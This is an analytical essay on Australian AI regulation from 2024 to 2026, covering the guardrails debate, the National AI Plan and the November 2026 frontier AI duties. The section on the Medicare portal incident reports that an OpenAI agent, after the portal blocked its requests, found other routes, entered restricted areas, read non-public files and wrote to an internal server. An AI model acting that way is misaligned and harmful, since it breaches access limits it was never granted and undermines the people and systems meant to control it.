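Sheard, Suzor and colleagues wrote *Submission to Productivity Commission Pillar 3* for ADM+S, a national research centre on automated decision-making. According to the Productivity Commission's summary, they argued that AI systems and their supply chains are so complex and opaque that any existing law is extremely difficult to apply to them, and that a general AI law would therefore help the other laws work.

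The hiring tool shows how this could happen. A woman the tool rejects may receive only a polite email. To bring a discrimination claim, she has to discover that software was involved, find out how it treated other women and link the result to her sex. The supermarket may have only her score. The software company may have test results, if it ran any tests, but it may have built the tool on another company's model that it cannot inspect. The supermarket can then blame the software company, which can blame the company that made the model.

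The guardrails would have required the supermarket to tell her about the software, and both companies to keep records. The Commission complained that the guardrails regulated processes instead of outcomes. The best answer is that, in this case, the process would produce the evidence needed to enforce the outcome.

ADM+S's *Australia's official plan for AI safety* adds that Australian courts have seen almost no test cases on AI in negligence, discrimination, consumer or administrative law. This weakens the Commission's claim that existing law offers more certainty than a new statute, since judges still have to work out how existing law applies to AI. The lack of cases does not prove that opacity is keeping victims out of court, because some victims may have settled and some harms may still be uncommon.

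The Productivity Commission replied that not every existing law needed guardrails to be enforceable, and that a single set of rules was too rigid for the variety of liability problems AI creates. In some high-risk uses it is already clear who is liable, so the guardrails would add nothing, while in others they would not be enough.

Both replies are correct but limited. A fraud victim may have no difficulty proving the fraud, whether or not the criminal used AI, and records can show what a system did without settling whether the supermarket or the software company should pay. These points defeat the strongest version of the argument, that no existing law can deal with AI until parliament passes a general one. But common duties to disclose and keep records could still be useful, and the Commission conceded that the guardrails might solve some liability problems. Claimants under discrimination,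 consumer and negligence law may all need the same information, which is a reason to create one common duty instead of adding a separate one to each law.

The presumption that Davis and colleagues proposed would initially settle who pays, because the rejected applicant could pursue the supermarket, which would then have to seek compensation from its supplier. But parliament could write that presumption without mentioning AI, by making whoever is responsible for a decision liable for it, however they reached it. The case for AI-specific law is stronger for testing and record-keeping requirements, because they address the opacity itself.

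### Whether binding rules would build trust

Supporters also argued that regulation would help the economy by making people more willing to use AI. Husic said in 2024 that getting the rules right "means building trust, increasing the use of the technology". The Productivity Commission agreed that consistent and reliable regulation could promote trust, and that trust made businesses more willing to invest, but it did not agree that this required new AI-specific law.

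Australians are wary of AI. Davis and colleagues cited a 2025 study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which only 36% of Australians were willing to trust AI and 78% were concerned about negative outcomes. They also cited August 2025 polling for the Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropic body, in which 61% chose a "balanced but firm" approach to government regulation of AI that would protect people while fostering innovation. When the pollsters removed that option, 64% supported strict regulation even if it meant less innovation and productivity.

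The 61% is not very informative, because few people object to balance and the Commission would describe its own approach in much the same way. The 64% is better evidence, since respondents had to accept a downside. Neither figure shows that people would use AI more if parliament passed the guardrails.

Low trust has not stopped Australians from using AI so far. The Productivity Commission reported a survey of 21 countries in which 49% of Australians had used AI in the past year, just above the average of 48%. But it found that Australian businesses seemed to be adopting AI more slowly than those overseas. Small firms were furthest behind. In early 2025, 33% of businesses with fewer than five employees had adopted AI, compared with 82% of those with 200 to 500. Distrust may explain part of that difference, but so may a lack of money, time or expertise, which the guardrails would not have provided.

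Trust may matter more where people cannot choose whether to deal with an AI system. A person can stop using a chatbot they distrust, but a job applicant cannot easily avoid an employer's software, and someone on welfare cannot take their claim to another government. High use in those settings would not show that people trusted the system. The polling is therefore better evidence of what voters want from their government than of what would raise productivity.

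## What the government decided, from August 2025 to November 2026

The government dropped the mandatory guardrails in December 2025, four months after the Productivity Commission asked it to pause them. In November 2026 it returned to binding rules, announcing six duties that would cover far fewer companies than the guardrails. The duties would apply only to frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models.

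### The roundtable and the retreat from an AI Act

Chalmers held his Economic Reform Roundtable in Canberra from 19 to 21 August 2025, two weeks after the interim report came out. He promised to review existing law, which the Commission wanted the government to do first.

Stephen Kennedy, the head of the prime minister's department, told the meeting that AI had been hard to control inside the government. *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time* (Middleton, 2026) reports that the government had tried to stop public servants from using personal AI accounts for work, but so many were already doing it that nobody could enforce the ban. The government then let them use commercial models if they kept classified and identifying information out. Kennedy's example is weak evidence of whether the guardrails would have worked, because they would have allowed high-risk AI on conditions rather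 than banning it. But it does show how far official attitudes had shifted towards using AI.

Ayres, who had inherited the guardrails from Husic, moved away from a dedicated AI law. Sakkal reported in 2025 that the government was preparing to halt the legislation and that Labor MPs were divided over it. Albanese had put Andrew Charlton, an economist, in charge of AI after the election, and Charlton had met frontier AI companies in Seattle and San Francisco the week before the roundtable. Middleton writes that some colleagues took his appointment as a sign that the government would give American technology companies what they wanted, although Charlton never argued for leaving AI unregulated.

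After the roundtable, the employment minister, Amanda Rishworth, kept unions and employers talking through regular informal meetings on AI. These became a formal body, the AI Employment and Workplaces Forum, in April 2026. Both sides wanted a coordinated national approach. Andrew McKellar, of the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, told Middleton that business was "not against standards" tailored to Australia but feared they could become a real constraint. Innes Willox of Ai Group wanted a single national approach, but not one piece of legislation as "the AI arbiter across the country". The ACTU still wanted more regulation, so the two sides did not agree on how binding the rules should be.

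### The AI Safety Institute and the National AI Plan

In November 2025 Ayres and Charlton, in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, announced a body to evaluate what new AI systems can do, share information and support action on possible risks. None of the tasks the ministers described involved enforcing rules. The institute sits inside the industry department and closely resembled the national advisory body that the Gradient Institute had asked for.

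The government released the National AI Plan on 2 December. Its three aims were to capture the opportunities of AI, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. The plan did not include the mandatory guardrails. In its safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources), the government promised to apply "fit-for-purpose legislation" and to "update and introduce targeted laws where needed". Every organisation that develops or uses AI would be responsible for identifying and responding to harms and for following best practice.

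This was close to the Commission's advice, because the government would deal with harms as they emerged instead of imposing one set of duties on all high-risk AI in advance. The plan went further than the interim report, in which the Commission had asked for a pause and accepted that some guardrails might still be needed once the reviews were complete. But it was looser about AI-specific regulation, which the Commission wanted only as a last resort. The phrase "targeted laws where needed" could mean either AI-specific or technology-neutral laws, which left ministers room for what they did a year later.

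For the supermarket with the hiring tool, and for the company that sold it the software, the plan meant no new duties.

### Sheldon's change of mind

Tony Sheldon, a Labor senator and former union leader, had chaired the Senate committee that recommended a single Act in November 2024. The Australian Government did not reply until April 2026. Its *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) stressed that AI affected every portfolio and required coordination between departments, industry, unions and civil society. The government rejected a single Act because, according to Middleton, drafting one would take too long and risked leaving gaps in existing laws.

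The first reason is fair, since a law for the whole economy has to work in hospitals, banks and warehouses. The second is weaker, because an AI Act would not repeal the Fair Work Act or discrimination law. It would leave gaps in those laws only if ministers treated it as a reason to stop amending them. Ministers could avoid that by passing the new Act and continuing to amend the existing laws, as Davis and colleagues had proposed.

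By August 2026 Sheldon no longer thought a single Act was the best option. He told Middleton that his knowledge of AI had grown a great deal since his committee reported. He now wanted existing laws to apply to AI companies and, where they did not technically apply, parliament to update them in line with their original intent. The Commission's method takes these steps in much the same order.

Sheldon still worried about acting too late. He said Uber had won so many customers before governments understood its business that governments failed to respond when it broke the rules, and workers suffered. The example is a reason to act early, but not a reason to prefer an AI Act to a quick amendment to workplace law. Charlton worried instead that, as with Uber, Australians would enjoy the convenience of AI while the profits went overseas.

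### The July 2026 standards

Several things pushed the government back towards regulation in 2026. AI companies wanted to build data centres in Australia, and their executives visited to ask for concessions. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, came in late March and argued for a copyright exemption to allow training on Australian works. State governments were competing for the investment, but many voters opposed it. In a poll that Middleton cites, only 23 per cent of Australians said they would be happy to have a data centre built nearby. In June the United States restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models, and Australia could not get them until it eased the restriction.

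Albanese responded on 15 July with a speech at the University of Sydney, *AI in Australia's interests*. He argued that AI needs land, energy and computing power, so Australia could "set the terms" for companies that wanted to build there, but only before they built, because it could not renegotiate afterwards. He compared AI with social media, where he thought governments had waited a decade too long. Husic had similarly argued for putting protections in place first, but Albanese applied this argument to companies that wanted something from Australia, which gave the government more bargaining power.

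In a release, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised a set of Australian Standards for AI that would build on the government's existing expectations for data centres. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that the standards would set rules on data centres' energy use and require AI companies to compensate Australian creatives. A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would draft the standards, and the government expected to introduce legislation in early 2027.

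The argument within Labor continued despite the plan. On the morning of the speech, SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan* (2026) reported a "doomed to failure" call from inside the party.

### The Medicare portal incident

On 24 September 2026 Albanese told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent, a model that can carry out tasks on its own, had broken into an Australian government website. The site was a public portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. *Press conference* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026), the transcript, sets out what investigators knew at the time.

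On 18 June OpenAI's research team used an internal model to look for information about public spending on medicine. The portal, run by the agency Services Australia, repeatedly blocked the model's requests. The model tried other routes, got into parts of the portal it had no permission to enter, read public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server. Albanese said there was no evidence that it had reached personal information or the agency's wider network.

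OpenAI told the government about the break-in on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened, by emailing a public mailbox. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reported that staff checked the mailbox only once a day. Services Australia passed the email to the national cyber security centre on 15 September. The agency's minister, Katy Gallagher, heard at the end of that week. Albanese called both the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable, and said so to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Most of the delay came before the email, though the government then took over a week to get the news to the prime minister.

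The incident did little direct damage, as Albanese later acknowledged, but it is relevant to the dispute in two ways. The first concerns who must report a data breach. That duty usually falls on the organisation that holds the data, but here the government learned what had happened from the company whose model broke in. A law that required only the victim to report would have been of little use until the victim discovered the breach.

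The second concerns criminal responsibility. In 2024 the industry department warned that many statutes assume a person makes the decision. OpenAI's model could have broken in without anyone at the company telling it to. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said in November that a company should never be able to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. Several Australian AI experts had wanted the government to prosecute.

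Albanese set up a taskforce, led by his department, to conduct a rapid review. The Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber defence, took part, as did the Office of AI and the AI Safety Institute. On 10 November the government published the taskforce's 18 recommendations and accepted them all. It withheld the full report, and Albanese suggested this was because of national security.

The taskforce recommended that the government consider making AI companies report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour (model behaviour that the developer did not intend). It also asked agencies to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation and a new offence of failing to prevent harm. Prosecutors would have to prove that a company was responsible for developing the model and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm, but not that it wanted the model to do something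 harmful. The government accepted these recommendations, which means it agreed to consider the changes but had not yet decided to create the offence.

### The rules announced in November 2026

On the same day, Albanese announced that the AI standards legislation would include binding safety and security rules. As So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, lists them, frontier AI companies would have to:

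- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment;
- identify and reduce major risks from their models;
- tell the government about cyber incidents;
- allow independent assessment of their models;
- publish and maintain a framework for safety and security, covering governance, risk management and transparency;
- adapt as standards and rules change with the technology.

Under the planned enforcement system, the AI Safety Institute would assess the models, and a new AI safety regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that broke the rules. The institute had been an advisory body a year earlier.

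None of this is law yet. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), legislation must first establish the regulator. Albanese announced the rules without introducing a bill, and EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported that the government had set no date for one. The only timetable, from July, pointed to early 2027.

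The new rules share some methods with the 2024 guardrails, including risk management, security and testing, but they apply to different companies for different reasons.

| | Mandatory guardrails, 2024 | Frontier rules, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI, including developers of general-purpose models | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
| What triggers a duty | A use that could seriously harm people, or a model's general capabilities | Developing the most advanced models; for reporting, a cyber incident |
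| Who checks the system | Undecided: the developer, a third party or a regulator | The AI Safety Institute |
| Who hears about failures | Mainly other firms in the supply chain | The government |
| Who enforces the rules | Undecided: existing regulators or an AI regulator | A dedicated AI safety regulator |

The hiring tool shows how much narrower the 2026 rules are. Neither the supermarket nor the software company would have any of the six duties. If the software company had built its tool on a frontier model, the model's developer would have to manage major risks and let the institute test the model, but nobody would have to check how the finished tool treated women or tell a rejected applicant that a machine had scored her.

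The new rules would also do little for a supermarket worker whose case unions have raised with the government. Middleton reports that the worker, with 30 years' experience, received a written warning after an AI monitoring system reported scanning mistakes at the checkout. The employer did not explain what error rate it would accept or how it verified the alerts, and it later issued a final warning. If the 2024 guardrails had applied to that system, the employer would have had to disclose the AI's part in the decision and provide a way to contest it. Making the most advanced models more secure would not change how an employer uses such a system.

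The 2026 rules fit the Medicare incident better than the guardrails would have. The department had designed its conformity assessment for systems about to go on the market, whereas OpenAI was using an internal model for research. A duty to maintain security controls throughout development could apply to that model before any customer used it. The requirement to notify the government quickly also addresses the twelve weeks of silence.

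It is less clear whether the rules meet the Commission's last-resort test. They are AI-specific, since they apply to a company because of the models it develops. The case for making developers report incidents is good, because doing so would help close a specific gap that the Medicare break-in exposed. The case for independent assessment rests more on the general danger of advanced models, which the Gradient Institute had emphasised, than on the June incident. The government had not published a gap analysis that ruled out technology-neutral alternatives to each of the six duties, and the full review that might have contained one remained secret.

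The government will also have to define which developers count as frontier AI companies. It describes them as developers of the most technologically advanced models but has not said how advanced a model must be, a question the department struggled with in 2024. A threshold set too high would miss capable models from smaller developers, and a fixed one would soon cover models that are no longer unusual.

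### Reactions to the new rules

The ACTU was delighted, and said in *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation* (2026) that unions had campaigned for legislated protections since 2024 and that the Medicare breach proved AI companies could not regulate themselves. It wanted the protections in place before any company trained frontier models in Australia.

The same release shows that much of the unions' programme remained unmet. Qantas had announced that day that it would cut and outsource 850 jobs as it sped up its use of AI, and the ACTU also mentioned dismissals at the banks NAB and ANZ and the software company Canva. It said workers needed protection from companies that used AI to cut jobs and intensify work. The six duties do not cover those decisions. They include nothing like the AI Implementation Agreements and would not require Qantas to consult anyone.

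OpenAI said it would work with the government on drafting the law while studying the recommendations and continuing its own investigation. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked who would do the testing. Its chief executive, Prins Ralson, wanted the government to set clear requirements for the skills of people who assess models and investigate incidents. Staffing is a practical weakness in the plan, because a duty to allow independent assessment achieves little if the institute cannot find people able to do it.

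Anna-Maria Arabia, the chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, said the standards would improve security but that the regulator would be effective only if Australia became part of the frontier AI supply chain. She wanted to attract the computing used for training, and she saw copyright licensing as the main obstacle. Her argument partly addresses the old objection that Australia cannot enforce rules on overseas developers, since a company with an expensive data centre in Sydney has more to lose than one that only sells subscriptions. But companies can also ask for weaker copyright law in return for building in Australia, and the models of a company that does not build there can still reach Australian websites.

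Albanese called Australia "a first mover". That may be true of some of his plans for data centres, but it describes binding AI rules in general less well, because most OECD countries already had broad AI laws by the Commission's count in 2025.

Wood gave a speech on regulation in August 2026, three months before the new rules, but did not discuss AI-specific law. According to Middleton, Albanese said that month, in another context, that the Commission generally presented "the economic rationalist view of the world".
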